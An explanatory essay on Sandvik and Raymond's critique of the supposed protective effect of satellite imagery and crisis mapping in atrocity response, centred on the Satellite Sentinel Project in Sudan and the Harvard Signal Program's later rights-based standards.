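# Sandvik and Raymond's Theory of Harm for Atrocity-Response Technology

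## The belief that watching atrocities protects civilians

Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Nathaniel Raymond's *Beyond the Protective Effect* (2017) is an article about the use of information and communication technologies (ICTs), such as satellite imagery, digital maps, phones and data platforms, in response to mass atrocities. Mass atrocities are large-scale, deliberate violence against civilians, such as genocide, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. The article appeared in a special issue of *Genocide Studies and Prevention* titled *Information and Communications Technologies in Mass Atrocities Research and Response*. Sandvik is a Norwegian legal scholar in the University of Oslo's department of criminology and sociology of law. Raymond, a human rights investigator, then ran the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's Signal Program, which studied the use of technology in humanitarian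 crises. They found little evidence that using ICTs prevents atrocities or protects people from them, and they argued that the tools can themselves do harm. Because practitioners had no agreed standards for weighing that risk, Sandvik and Raymond proposed a first theory of how the harm occurs.

*The Myth of ICT's Protective Effect in Mass Atrocity Response* (2017), Sandvik and Raymond's own summary of the article, sorts the uses of ICTs into two broad categories. In the first, organisations watch a dangerous area to learn what is happening there, so that they or others can protect the population and direct a response. In the second, they record evidence of alleged crimes for courts or public campaigns. The same image can serve both purposes. A photograph of a burning village may show an aid agency where survivors need help and later show a prosecutor when the fire started. If nobody in the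 village survived, the photograph could still succeed as evidence, even though protection had failed.

According to Sandvik and Raymond, organisations were drawn to this technology because it costs much less than sending people and works from a distance, in places too dangerous or too closed for investigators and aid workers to enter. They came to treat ICTs as "force multipliers" that could supplement staff on the ground and sometimes replace them.

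*ICTs for the Prevention of Mass Atrocity Crimes* (2010) is an early statement of the hope behind this work. It was published by ICT4Peace, an organisation that promotes technology for peacebuilding, and proposed that satellite imagery, computer-aided analysis and forensic science could help to prevent or limit genocidal violence, before it begins and in places that have just been through it. ICT4Peace acknowledged that people also use ICTs to bring about genocide, but set that subject aside.

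### The Satellite Sentinel Project

The most ambitious attempt to act on the hope, the Satellite Sentinel Project (SSP), began in the same year. On 4 October 2010, the actor George Clooney and John Prendergast, co-founder of the anti-genocide group the Enough Project, travelled to Abyei, a region that northern and southern Sudan both claimed. Southerners were to vote on independence in January 2011, and many feared a return to a civil war that had killed more than two million people over two decades. According to *Making the World a Witness* (2012), SSP's report on its own pilot phase, the project grew out of Clooney asking on the trip why anybody could look at his house in Los Angeles on Google Earth while nobody could see what was happening along the Sudanese border. SSP launched less than three months later, on 29 December 2010.

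Not On Our Watch, a charity that Clooney had founded with other actors, provided an initial $750,000, and it and Clooney together contributed about $2 million over the eighteen-month pilot. Marcus's *'Anti-genocide paparazzi' monitor Sudanese conflict* (2012) gave $2 million as the yearly cost. The satellite company DigitalGlobe donated more than 300,000 square kilometres of imagery. A United Nations satellite office led the image analysis for the first six months, Google supplied mapping software, and the web firm Trellon built the site. The Enough Project gathered reports from Sudan and ran the publicity. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative housed the operations staff, with Raymond as first director of operations, in charge of analysing the data and devising a method, as none yet existed. The donated imagery matters to the claim that such work is cheap because, as Raymond, Davies and colleagues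 explained in *While We Watched* (2013), the price of satellite images was one reason no civilian group had built anything similar before.

The method combined reports from the ground with satellite images. Jonathan Hutson, communications director for both the Enough Project and SSP, told WNYC Studios in 2011 that he interviewed confidential sources in Sudan and passed their accounts to Harvard. Staff and student volunteers there tagged each report, whether in English, Arabic or another language, with a time and coordinates. The analysts pointed the satellites where reports clustered. A pass could capture about 3,000 square kilometres, and Marcus found the team arguing each morning over which area to choose. The analysts then measured the objects in the new images and compared them with public lists of the weapons that each army reportedly owned. They described an object as "consistent with"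 a given type of tank and never wrote that they had seen one, because imagery without confirmation from the ground could support only an interpretation.

Earlier human rights groups had mostly compared old images to document destruction after the event, but SSP's analysts tried to detect military preparations. When Sudan's army built elevated all-weather roads towards Abyei through areas without major oil production, the analysts inferred that it planned to move armoured vehicles in the rainy season. The team produced 28 reports during the pilot. In June 2012 Harvard withdrew from the project, and its staff moved to the Signal Program, which set out to write standards for this kind of work.

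### The protective effect and its four routes

Sandvik and Raymond criticise the belief that the use of ICTs itself prevents atrocities or protects civilians, which they call the "Protective or Preventative Effect", or protective effect for short. This causal claim is stronger than the claim that good information helps people who are already protecting civilians. They treat the protective effect as a theory of change, which is an organisation's account of how its activity will produce the result it wants. They find that it rests on a further assumption, the "ambient protective effect", that gathering more data about a dangerous area makes the people in it safer. These data cover large or inaccessible territories and could not be obtained otherwise. The word "ambient" suggests that everyone under observation benefits, whether or not anybody sets out to help them in particular.

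Sandvik and Raymond name four ways the extra data might make people safer, and a believer may rely on one or several. The list is their reconstruction, as critics, of what practitioners assumed, though Raymond had been one of those practitioners. They describe each way in a single sentence, but each depends on several steps and fails if any one of them does.

Deterrence is the rationale best documented in statements by SSP's founders. "Deterrence is our objective," Prendergast declared on launch day, in The Christian Science Monitor's *George Clooney-backed satellite project to monitor volatile Sudan* (2010), and Clooney wanted would-be perpetrators to know that they were being watched. For this to work, commanders must know about the monitoring and believe that it can tie an attack to them. They must also expect exposure to bring consequences, such as a trial or sanctions, that outweigh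 what they hope to gain. Hutson said that whoever committed atrocities might stand trial. The case of Ahmed Haroun, governor of South Kordofan, shows how weak the link between exposure and punishment can be. The International Criminal Court had indicted him in 2007 for alleged crimes in Darfur, yet in April 2012 a video showed him urging troops to bring nobody back alive, as Kumar and Prendergast recounted in *Clooney’s Satellites Detect Sudan Threat*. For commanders who do fear exposure, hiding is easier than restraint. Raymond told Marcus in 2012 that Sudanese troops had begun to cover tanks with tarpaulins and wait for clouds before attacking. He took this as proof that SSP had complicated their decisions, and it probably had, but the troops were still attacking.

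The public-outcry route depends on citizens of countries with the power to intervene. They must see the images, believe them, and care more than they did after written testimony. They must then press their governments, the governments must give way, and the governments' action must reach the threatened area in time and help the people there. This resembles an older theory of human rights campaigning, the "boomerang model" of the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, in which local groups whose own state blocks them send information abroad, and foreign organisations and governments use it to put pressure on that state. Livingston's *Digital Affordances and Human Rights Advocacy* (2016) applies the model to SSP. Livingston concludes that satellites strengthen the evidence and so the pressure, but it is less clear that abusive governments then change their conduct.

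Even the belief that images are undeniable proved shaky. When SSP reported white objects consistent with body bags in the town of Kadugli in July 2011, the American special envoy to Sudan replied that the same objects had been there before the fighting. SSP responded with images from June that did not show them, and Livingston knew of no American rebuttal. By then the dispute was about the images rather than the killings. Public outcry was nonetheless central to SSP's plan. Hutson told WNYC Studios that the project gave the public information it could use to press policymakers.

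In the same answer, Hutson came close to disowning the next route, actionable intelligence, when he said the point was not to tell President Obama or the UN Security Council things they did not already know from their own satellites. As Sandvik and Raymond describe this route, non-governmental groups watch places that governments neglect, and governments learn something new that moves them to act. This works only if governments had failed to act because they lacked information, and if officials trust an outside analysis enough to rely on it. Raymond and colleagues later acknowledged that governments had better satellites and secret sources, that SSP could not compare its findings with theirs, and that it did not know what information, if any, would have tipped a decision to intervene. Still, SSP's staff did not wholly abandon the idea. They counted briefings to the American president and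 the National Security Council among the pilot's achievements, and Raymond and colleagues began their own account from the premise that a shortage of credible information may hold back an international response.

Early warning is the only way watching can protect civilians without first influencing a foreign government or the perpetrators. Analysts must detect preparations for an attack and identify the likely target in time. The warning must then reach the people in danger in a form they can understand and trust, and they must have somewhere safer to go and a way to get there. People at SSP disagreed about whether they were giving such warnings. Hutson said that they had warned the citizens of Kurmuk, a rebel-held town in Blue Nile state, in advance in September 2011. But Benjamin Davies, the deputy director of operations, told Marcus the following June, "We don't directly warn anyone."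 The team published its reports at about seven in the morning, East African time, and relied on radio and television to carry them. Marcus wrote that some 1,500 civilians escaped to Ethiopia after the Kurmuk report. But the UN refugee agency gave that figure on the same day SSP issued its warning, and it attributed the flight to air strikes.

A warning system run by the threatened community would have fewer points of failure than one that relies on analysts in Massachusetts publishing reports about Blue Nile. In *Technology for civilian self-protection*, Kaplan and Rhoads (2025) study how people in war zones use phones and other ICTs to alert one another and find help, a subject they describe as underexplored.

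The scheme fits the statements of SSP's founders and staff well on deterrence and public outcry, partly on early warning, and only loosely on actionable intelligence. It also omits documentation, an aim they stated from the first day. In his launch message, which Look to the Stars published as *George Clooney's Message to Stop the War*, Clooney promised that if war crimes did occur, there would at least be plenty of evidence for the International Criminal Court. The Enough Project's *Past Campaigns* also lists both deterring and documenting threats to civilians. SSP could therefore fail on all four routes and still keep part of its promise by documenting those threats.

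Sandvik and Raymond go beyond the four routes and trace the belief in a protective effect to "technological utopianism", the view that technological change is inevitable, free of problems and progressive. This is too strong a description of SSP. On launch day David Yanagizawa-Drott, the Harvard economist who was to evaluate the project, told The Christian Science Monitor that it would be very hard to show whether it had prevented a genocide. Charlie Clements, who oversaw Harvard's part, wrote in the 2012 report that the team had worried whether publishing military intelligence might provoke escalation and preventive strikes. The people involved saw the danger but had no tested way of estimating it, a criticism that Sandvik and Raymond also make and can support more easily.

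### The case for watching

Defenders of the Satellite Sentinel Project could point to a correct public forecast. In seven reports between January and April 2011, the Harvard team described new roads, a fuelling station at a military airstrip, attack helicopters and massed armour around Abyei, and warned of an invasion. Sudan's army seized Abyei town on 21 May. The founders' accounts of the lead time vary from one month to nearly two. The project also counted more than 8,000 news articles that cited its work, and reported that investigators at the International Criminal Court had used its images. Clements wrote that the people behind the project had unequivocally "changed the course of history", but in the same sentence he gave historians 25 to 50 years to put the matter into perspective.

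These are measures of accuracy and attention. One endorsement in the report, from the journalist Rebecca Hamilton, called the invasion "perhaps the most clearly forecast crisis in history", but the forecasting did not prevent it.

The better argument for SSP is that it supplied evidence nobody else made public. Khartoum kept foreign journalists and aid workers out of much of the border region, and the accounts that emerged were often second-hand and largely impossible to confirm. SSP could check a report of a burned village against an image taken that week. Kumar and Prendergast defended the project in these terms in 2013, but conceded that while satellites could provide the warning, policymakers had to act on it. Sandvik and Raymond draw almost the same distinction between knowing about an atrocity and doing something about it.

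In *Sensors Everywhere* (2017), published in the same journal issue as the critique, Christoph Koettl makes a more careful case for satellite imagery and mobile phones. Drawing on Amnesty International's work, he argues that they add value to research on atrocities because they reduce uncertainty. They supply information where there was little and help investigators judge the quality of what they already have. He distinguishes this from delivering "truth", a promise he thinks only leads to disappointment. His argument concerns what researchers can know, so it would hold even if satellites had never deterred a perpetrator. Martin-Shields (2017), in the same issue, observes that the excitement of the previous decade had already given way to closer analysis of what the tools could do. Sandvik and Raymond were therefore criticising a belief that some of their colleagues had begun to qualify.

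Some years later, Raymond bluntly defended SSP in a podcast carried by iVoox. Critics had objected that South Sudan was no place for humanitarian experiments paid for by a film star, and he accepted the point. He said SSP had always been an experiment and a "Hail Mary pass", a losing American football team's last desperate throw, but asked whether the alternative was to "sit on our hands". Raymond's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a British parliamentary committee describes nearly 70 reports that his laboratory at Yale issued during the siege of El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region, again with the help of satellites.

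The defence of watching atrocities has force when there are few other ways to protect civilians, as in Sudan after the UN mission's mandate ended in July 2011. It assumes that watching could protect civilians, even if this is unlikely, and that a failed attempt would leave them no worse off than no attempt. Sandvik and Raymond reject the second assumption.

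## Sandvik and Raymond's theory of harm

Monitoring an atrocity can leave its victims worse off if the monitors give the attackers useful information or a reason to hurry. Sandvik and Raymond surveyed current uses of information and communication technologies for "harms and hazards". A hazard is something that could injure people, such as a public map of where displaced families are sleeping, and a harm is the injury itself. This account is based on the article's abstract and Sandvik and Raymond's June 2017 summary, which contain an argument but no list of categories of harm.

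In the summary, Sandvik and Raymond are mainly concerned with civilians in the places under observation. The harm to them may be direct or indirect. The technology may expose civilians to new and fast-changing risks, or it may make the perpetrators behave worse. People who want violence can also use data gathered from the public. Sandvik and Raymond argue that organisations tend to overlook these dangers because they believe the technology protects civilians.

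### How well the argument holds

Sandvik and Raymond think the protective effect hides harm because an organisation that counts gathering data as a form of protection has little reason to ask whether the gathering could hurt anyone. The earlier article *Humanitarian technology* (Sandvik, Jumbert, Karlsrud and colleagues, 2014) suggests something milder, that aid workers did discuss bad outcomes but usually concluded that better organisation, better equipment or clearer standards would deal with them.

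The Satellite Sentinel Project fits the milder description. Clements recalled the worry about escalation and preventive strikes in the project's pilot report, and traced it to the release of "intelligence not even available to the antagonists". He contrasted this danger with the hope that publication could prevent mass violence or let civilians flee, but did not say how the team chose between these possibilities. According to the project's *Siege* (2012), analysts issued a "human security alert" when a build-up of forces, or of the roads and supplies behind them, showed that an armed group intended or was able to attack, detain or displace civilians or restrict their movement. These published criteria did not help the team choose, because they cover only the threat on the ground and not the possible effects of the alert itself.

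Sandvik and Raymond are more tentative about new risks to civilians. They write that a growing body of scholarship indicates that technology "may be, in some cases," creating such risks. Humanitarian agencies already recognise one of them. *Do no harm* (Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald 2017), an article on experiments in humanitarian aid, notes that the sector's common standards require agencies to handle sensitive information so that it does not endanger informants or anyone identifiable from it. This rule shows that professionals take the danger seriously, but not how often people are harmed.

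Clements had anticipated the claim that monitoring makes perpetrators behave worse. A commander who learns that outsiders have exposed his preparations might attack early, before the other side can respond. SSP's analysts instead saw concealment, including the tarpaulins that Raymond described and camouflaged army vehicles near Kurmuk in September 2011. Camouflage makes monitoring harder, but it does not by itself injure civilians, and an army at war also has reason to hide from enemy forces. Evidence of provocation would have to show, for example, that an attack came sooner or killed more people because of a published report.

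Sandvik and Raymond's summary also leaves a tension unresolved. Deterrence and provocation both depend on commanders caring who is watching. If monitoring fails to deter commanders because they are indifferent to it, it is unlikely to provoke them either. Monitoring could still restrain some commanders and provoke others, but a theory of harm would then have to explain which commanders it restrains and which it provokes.

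Sandvik and Raymond's only concrete example is a riot. They write that people can use crowd-sourced data to foment violence as well as to prevent it, but they do not name a riot or explain how the data would start one. Residents might, for example, send in reports of attacks to a website that maps them with the attackers' ethnicity, and a crowd could then use the map to choose a neighbourhood for revenge. Accurate reports would serve this purpose just as well as false ones.

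The 2014 article gives a real example of violent people using the same kind of technology as aid workers. Sandvik and colleagues wrote that radio had historically been the most important humanitarian information technology, yet in 1994 the broadcasts of Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines helped to incite the mass killing in Rwanda. The Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022) likewise says that new technologies have changed how such crimes are committed and prevented. But the Rwandan broadcasters did not need anything aid agencies had collected. An organisation deciding whether to open a crisis map has to ask what the map would add to the phones and radios that violent groups already have.

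Sandvik and Raymond call crowd-sourced data "neutral" in the sense that either side can use them. Sandvik and colleagues had argued in 2014 that technology is neither bad nor neutral, because it changes power relationships between the people who use it and the people it affects. If the data are neutral, an organisation can reduce the harm by controlling who sees them. But access controls will not be enough if collecting the data already shifts power towards whoever holds them, and the safest choice may then be to collect less.

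Sandvik and Raymond's distinction between knowing about an atrocity and stopping it needs the least new evidence. SSP's forecast did not prevent the invasion of Abyei. This failure removes the benefit that organisations usually weigh against the risk, although it does not show that the forecast harmed anyone. If a project has not been shown to protect civilians, even a small chance that it endangers them is hard to justify as protection. The project might still be worth running to collect evidence for a court, but civilians would then bear a present risk for a trial that may come years later, if at all.

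### An illustration: the road through Toroge

One of SSP's reports illustrates how these harms might arise in practice. The example describes what various people could have done with the report, and there is no record here that any of them used it to hurt civilians.

The Satellite Sentinel Project's *Chokepoint*, published on 27 January 2012, reported at least a battalion of Sudan's army at Toroge in South Kordofan. The town lay on the main route that civilians reportedly took from the Nuba Mountains to Yida, a camp of at least 24,000 refugees about 45 kilometres to the south, in South Sudan. About 200,000 civilians remained in the mountains, under bombardment and close to starvation. The project reported 80 to 90 tent-like structures at the base and published a close-up taken two days earlier, with labels marking the fortification, the vehicle positions, a towed artillery piece, three apparent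 infantry fighting vehicles and four apparent heavy armoured vehicles.

A family that heard about the report in time could have avoided the road. But SSP did not identify a safer one, so the family would have had to find its own way around the army or stay where food was running out. In *Satellites Capture Battle for Control of Main Refugee Route Out of Sudan*, Zapata (2012) quoted an aid group's warning that food in two nearby localities would last the average family no more than two or three months, at one meal a day. Zapata also reported that the flow of refugees into Yida had shrunk to a trickle since a battle at Toroge on 25 and 26 January. This decline began before SSP published its report, so the report cannot have caused it.

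The army could have learned from the report how much of its base outsiders could see, and then hidden its armour better or blocked the road somewhere else. In the text beside the pictures, SSP wrote that sources had told it directly about air raids on Tagoli, in the Buram locality, on 24 January. SSP named nobody, but an officer who read that sentence could have concluded that someone near Tagoli was talking to foreigners, and gone looking for them.

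The rebels, the Sudan People's Liberation Army-North, could have used the labelled picture to aim at the artillery, but they did not need it to find the base. According to Zapata's sources, they had already attacked the army from the mountains above Toroge on 25 January, two days before SSP published. The army had about 2,000 troops in the area and held the town after bringing in about 1,000 more. The rebels reportedly retook it on 27 February, a month after the report came out, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that the picture helped.

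Even if it did help, the effect on civilians is uncertain. A rebel victory might have reopened the road, but it might also have convinced the army that SSP was scouting for the rebels and led it to punish people it suspected of supplying the information. Clements's worry about preventive strikes also applies, because a commander who sees his defences in a public report has a reason to attack before his enemy can use the information.

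Of all their readers, SSP's partners tried most openly to influence foreign governments. Raymond told VOA in *Sudan Accused of Cutting Off Civilian Escape Route* (2012) that the pictures showed a clear attempt to create a choke point for fleeing civilians. In the Enough Project's *Satellites Catch Apparent Artillery Barrage as Sudan Armed Forces Create Choke Point* (2012), John Prendergast called on the United States and other countries to send aid across the border and break the blockade. Governments could do that, put pressure on Khartoum, or do nothing. The appeal carried some risk, because some people in the mountains who heard of it might have put off leaving in the hope of a convoy, and they would have been worse off if none came.

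To establish any of these possibilities, an investigator would have to show that someone saw the report, learned something new from it, acted on it and so harmed civilians who would otherwise have been safer. The rebels attacked two days before publication, so it is doubtful that they learned much from the report. Showing that the report protected civilians would require the same kind of evidence, and the evidence about Toroge does not establish that either.

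### Harm when the technology works

*Do no harm*, which Sandvik wrote with Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Sean Martin McDonald, appeared in October 2017, four months after the summary of the atrocity article. It offers the explicit categories that the summary lacks, but they apply to humanitarian aid in general. The authors model it on security professionals' practice of listing possible threats to a system. They distinguish harm to the people aid organisations serve from harm to the organisations themselves, and ask planners to consider the distribution of harm, the use of scarce resources, legal liability and damage to reputation.

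Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald use "distribution of harm" to mean that an organisation that decides who receives aid also influences who bears the risks of an untested system. They borrow the idea of "ethical variability" from the anthropologist Adriana Petryna, who studied how drug companies lowered ethical standards as they recruited subjects for medical trials around the world. Aid agencies may likewise treat people in a crisis as suitable for experiments that citizens of richer countries would not accept.

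Their main example of wasted resources is the response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Humanitarian organisations sought phone companies' call records to trace infected people's contacts. The records could not show transmission, because they give only a phone's approximate location and Ebola spreads through contact with an infected person's body fluids. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald regard the diversion of money and attention from useful work as a more serious harm than the privacy problems on which debate about the project has concentrated. They add that the organisations probably obtained the records illegally and so exposed themselves to lawsuits. For atrocity monitoring, the equivalent question is how else a project's money and staff could have been used to help the same civilians.

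The article's most useful idea for a theory of harm is its distinction between the risks of failure and the risks of success. The UN refugee agency's use of biometric registration, which it first tried in 2002, provides examples of both. In Kenya's refugee camps, network failures delayed, disrupted or cancelled food distributions. In Kenya's Dadaab camps, the system was designed to check refugees' biometric data against those of Kenyan nationals. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald argue that this matching exposed refugees to new forms of intrusion and insecurity, at a time when states increasingly associated migration with terrorism. They infer this danger from the political setting, whereas the disruption of food distributions is documented.

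The same separation clarifies the Toroge case. The harm comes from failure if an analyst mistakes a market for a military camp and somebody shells it, but from success if an accurate picture helps a gunner find his target. SSP's cautious "consistent with" wording guarded against error but not against the danger that accurate information could help an attacker, which sharper images and better-trained analysts would increase.

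*Do no harm* warns that armies and intelligence services may get hold of humanitarian data, but its cases mostly concern agencies, companies and the people who receive aid. It gives less attention to a perpetrator who reads what an organisation publishes and responds to it. Sandvik and Raymond's theory adds this perpetrator, whose reaction is the hardest part of atrocity monitoring to predict.

Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald put the burden of proof on the organisation that introduces a new tool, though they admit that it is difficult to prove an untested tool will do no harm. They reject the assumption that trying anything in an emergency is better than doing nothing. A defender of SSP could object that requiring proof of safety in advance would have kept the project from starting. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald accept that an emergency may justify faster testing, but only within limits set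 beforehand. They contrast vaccine testing with the much weaker testing of predictive data models before use in a crisis. This comparison is fair for many aid projects but harder to apply to satellite monitoring of a war, because researchers cannot easily test how a commander will react on a small scale before they publish.

### Harm to men

In *Technology, Dead Male Bodies, and Feminist Recognition* (2018), Sandvik extended the theory to harm suffered by men. The examples are drone strikes and refugee screening, which both use data to sort people by whether they are worth protecting. *Dead Male Bodies* (2018), a blog post by Sandvik on the same argument, explains that in so-called signature strikes, armed forces may kill men without knowing who they are. The men are selected because they are of military age, live where terrorists operate and behave in ways that resemble what terrorists do.

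The argument about refugees is that aid organisations neglect men. They assume that women and children are the most vulnerable, so they collect data with those groups in mind, and the data then appear to confirm the original priorities. Men's problems go unnoticed, and a man whom an algorithm has passed over can seldom find out why or appeal. Sandvik cites Canada's 2015 announcement that it would resettle unaccompanied men only if they identified themselves as non-heterosexual. This example shows a government excluding men by policy, but it does not demonstrate Sandvik's further claim that data-driven screening makes such exclusion worse.

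Drone targeting is also very different from atrocity response, since its operators are not trying to protect the men they watch, but the extension is still relevant to monitoring. Sandvik notes that extrajudicial killings and disappearances overwhelmingly affect young, poor men who are not white. A project that treated every man of fighting age as a combatant would therefore miss many of the civilians it was meant to protect.

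### The demand for cases

Charles Martin-Shields's commentary in the same journal issue provides a standard for judging the theory. In *Information Communication Technologies in Atrocity Response and Prevention*, Martin-Shields (2017) argued that the field had reached a stage where practice must inform theory, and that theory grounded in empirical examples would lead to better data collection and so to a better understanding of what the technology does. Martin-Shields credited the articles in the symposium with building on policy and field experience.

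Sandvik and Raymond meet only part of this demand, judging by their abstract and summary. They surveyed existing practice, and Raymond had directed the best-known project of its kind. But the summary does not identify any civilian harmed by monitoring or give a place and date for such harm, and the riot it describes is hypothetical. Another article in that issue of *Genocide Studies and Prevention*, by Karen Naimer, Widney Brown and Ranit Mishori, has a narrower focus. It covers the design and deployment of MediCapt, a mobile tool for documenting forensic evidence of sexual violence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A theory of harm needs case studies that are equally focused. For a monitoring project, they would have to record what each side knew before a report came out, what it did afterwards and what happened to the civilians nearby.

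## The Harvard Signal Program and the dispute over standards

After Harvard's staff left the Satellite Sentinel Project (SSP) for the Signal Program on Human Security and Technology in June 2012, the Enough Project and DigitalGlobe kept SSP running. According to SSP's pilot report, the new programme aimed to establish the first codified technical standards and professional ethics for crisis mapping. Crisis mappers combine reports, imagery and location data into maps of an unfolding emergency, often with the help of volunteers. The 2017 article belongs to the same effort. Sandvik and Raymond described their theory of harm as "a critical component of developing ethical standards". It seems hard to write a rule against an injury without some idea of how the injury happens.

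### The call for an ethical compass

In February 2012, while still running SSP, Raymond called for standards in Global Brief's *Crisis Mapping Needs an Ethical Compass*, written with Jonathan Hutson and SSP analyst Caitlin Howarth. They feared that mappers might give useful intelligence to violent people, expose their informants or lose sensitive data to hackers. They also asked what happens to civilians if the data are wrong and if they are right. Five years later, *Do no harm* separated the risks of failure from the risks of success in much the same way.

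None of their alarming examples showed that a crisis map had injured anyone. In Sudan, helicopter gunships left an airbase within three hours of an SSP report revealing them, which is evidence of evasion. Protesters suffered because Syrian intelligence teams identified them from video footage, but the three did not trace the footage to a mapping project. They argued that even a map of clinics or food distribution points could attract an attack. They cited the Pakistani Taliban's threats against foreign aid workers after the 2010 floods, but did not say that the Taliban had used a map.

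Raymond, Howarth and Hutson wanted shared methods for evaluating projects, guidelines for keeping informants safe, and a way to hold practitioners to both. They thought the field was more accountable to its donors than to the people it mapped. They also wanted a ruling on whether experimental mapping counts as human subjects research, which would require approval from an ethics board. In their view, governments and companies that control satellites and phone networks needed clear legal duties to protect or release crisis data.

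Their model was the Sphere standards, the minimum standards that aid agencies wrote after the Rwandan refugee crisis of 1994. In the camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, agencies had fed perpetrators of the genocide who were regrouping and rearming. The three urged crisis mappers to regulate themselves before they had a "Goma moment" of their own.

### Meier's reply

Patrick Meier had co-directed an earlier crisis-mapping programme at Harvard and co-founded the Crisis Mappers Network. In *Stranger than Fiction*, a post on iRevolutions, he agreed that the issues were of paramount importance but complained that the article contained nothing new. The post is bad-tempered, and much of it concerns whether the three had done enough research, but it contains a serious argument.

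Meier pointed out that work on standards had already begun. In 2011 the charity World Vision had brought mappers together with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Oxfam, the UN's humanitarian coordination office and Harvard's own humanitarian initiative to discuss consent, verification and how to avoid harm. The ICRC was now drafting data protection rules. The Crisis Mappers' conference had also produced a working group on security and privacy, which included one of the three critics. On this view, a separate call for standards risked duplicating work that the most experienced protection agency was already leading.

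Meier also asked whom the standards would bind. The Crisis Mappers Network was an informal group of some 3,500 members, and the Standby Volunteer Task Force had more than 750 volunteers. Many other people put maps online without belonging to any group, and a profession can discipline only its members. He added that established aid agencies needed new data protection rules just as much, and that SSP's staff, who mainly studied satellite images of Sudan, were outsiders to crowdsourcing. Raymond, Howarth and Hutson had partly anticipated the question of membership. They acknowledged that many people might not know their work counted as crisis mapping, and proposed starting with an agreed definition.

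The record of the World Vision meeting supports both sides. Searle and Wynn-Pope (2011), in *Crisis Mapping, Humanitarian Principles and the application of Protection Standards*, confirm that the ICRC had published professional standards in 2009 and was revising them to deal with new technology. But the participants left basic questions open, including how volunteers could obtain informed consent from people whose social media posts they collected, and whether a mapper who found a report of unaccompanied children had to tell UNICEF. They still disagreed about how much of a crisis map of Libya, which the UN had commissioned that year, should have been public. Searle and Wynn-Pope also recorded that the implications of mapping lawful military activity were not well understood, although SSP had been mapping armies for almost a year by then.

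Meier was right that people were working on standards, and his critics overstated the complaint that nobody had been chosen to bring those people together. Raymond, Howarth and Hutson were right that mappers did not yet have rules they could use. Meier conceded that manuals "certainly need to be written", and added that people were writing them. The larger disagreement was over who should write the standards. Meier trusted the volunteers and protection specialists who had already started, whereas the three wanted a wider process that included affected communities, governments, donors and companies.

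Neither side proposed that mapping should stop in the meantime. Meier regarded the lack of a manual as a normal result of rapid innovation. The three wanted standards in place before anyone came to harm, yet SSP published three more reports between their article and Harvard's departure. Raymond later took a firmer position, telling Devex in *A criticism of the innovation narrative* that humanitarians should create minimum technical standards rather than more pilot programmes. Learning by doing is harder to defend when mapping an army's positions, where the first mistake may kill someone, than when mapping earthquake damage, where volunteers can correct many of their mistakes.

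### The five rights of the Signal Code

By 2013 Raymond was arguing that aid organisations could no longer treat information only as a need, because people can make legal claims to a right but can only hope for charity to meet a need. The programme developed this idea in *The Signal Code* (January 2017), in which Greenwood, Howarth and colleagues set out five rights that apply whenever someone collects, analyses or publishes information as part of a humanitarian response. They derived the rights from existing human rights and humanitarian law, but also asked governments and agencies to recognise and codify them. The Code is therefore an argument about what the law implies, and it creates no binding rules of its own.

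A hypothetical case illustrates the practical effect of the rights. Suppose an organisation has received text messages about troops advancing on a village and has a new satellite image that shows the troops.

The right to information covers the means of sending and receiving it, and Greenwood and colleagues rank this right with food, water and shelter. The organisation would have a duty to warn the villagers in their own language, through a radio station or phone network they use. A report in English on a website would not be enough. A proper warning could save families who did not know the troops were coming, but it could not provide a safe road out, and the army could also hear a warning sent by radio.

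The right to protection comes closest to Sandvik and Raymond's theory, because it covers harm that results directly or indirectly from the use of technology or data. Greenwood and colleagues include the danger that data will help someone target a particular population. Before publishing an image, an organisation would have to consider who else could use it and remove any detail that pointed to an informant. This check might have led SSP to cut the sentence about its sources on the air raids at Tagoli. The check would be much less useful for predicting whether a commander would attack early after seeing his own position online. Greenwood and colleagues admitted that there had been little research on such harms, and made building that evidence one test of whether organisations respected the right.

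The right to privacy and security resembles ordinary data protection law. The organisation could collect only what it needed for a stated purpose, and would have to restrict access to the senders' details and delete them when it had finished. These precautions could stop a thief or a hostile intelligence service from identifying the senders, but they do not help with an image that the organisation publishes deliberately. Greenwood and colleagues try to close this gap by extending the right to "demographically identifiable information", which picks out a group by traits such as ethnicity or religion. A picture of huts can become such information when somebody lays it over a map of where each ethnic group lives. But the organisation may not notice the danger of such a combination because, as Raymond observes in a passage they quote, it is often most apparent to the person who intends the harm.

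Data agency means having a say in how others use data about oneself. The organisation would need the senders' informed consent to use their personal details, and would have to tell them who else might receive the messages, such as a court. An ethics board would have to review the project if it was experimental. An organisation cannot get consent from everyone living under a satellite's path, so for data about groups Greenwood and colleagues require it to notify people and invite their views where possible. This would prevent outsiders from experimenting on a village in secret. It would not protect the villagers from an attack they had agreed to risk, and no resident can accept that risk for the neighbours.

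Finally, the right to rectification and redress would oblige the organisation to correct false data and make amends for harm. Before anything went wrong, it would have to decide who would be responsible and how people could complain. If it had labelled a civilian building as a barracks, a quick correction might prevent a later attack. But the organisation could not recall every copy of the image, and survivors seeking compensation would face the same difficulty of proof as at Toroge.

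Greenwood and colleagues insist that nobody may use one of these rights to limit another. In the invented case, however, the right to information favours broadcasting the warning, while the right to protection may favour keeping quiet. The Code does not rank the two rights, so an organisation with an hour to decide would know what to consider but still not know whether to broadcast the warning.

### From rights to obligations

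The programme planned to start with rights, then move to the obligations of aid workers, and then to technical standards. Greenwood and colleagues wrote that nobody should draft minimum standards until there was agreement on the rights. Scarnecchia and colleagues (2017) defended the same order in a short commentary, *A Rights-Based Approach to Information in Humanitarian Assistance*. They admitted that new norms might seem naive while armed groups in Syria and South Sudan were violating the existing ones with apparent impunity. This concern matters even more for atrocity monitoring than for other aid, because armies can view the images too, and a code can restrain only the people who publish them.

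The programme took the second step in May 2018, with money from the International Organization for Migration. In *The Signal Code*, Campo, Howarth and colleagues (2018) listed nine obligations for aid workers: to base their information activities on people's needs, be competent to carry them out, involve the people affected, minimise harm, obtain meaningful consent, secure data, avoid weakening local capacity, coordinate with one another and account for what they do.

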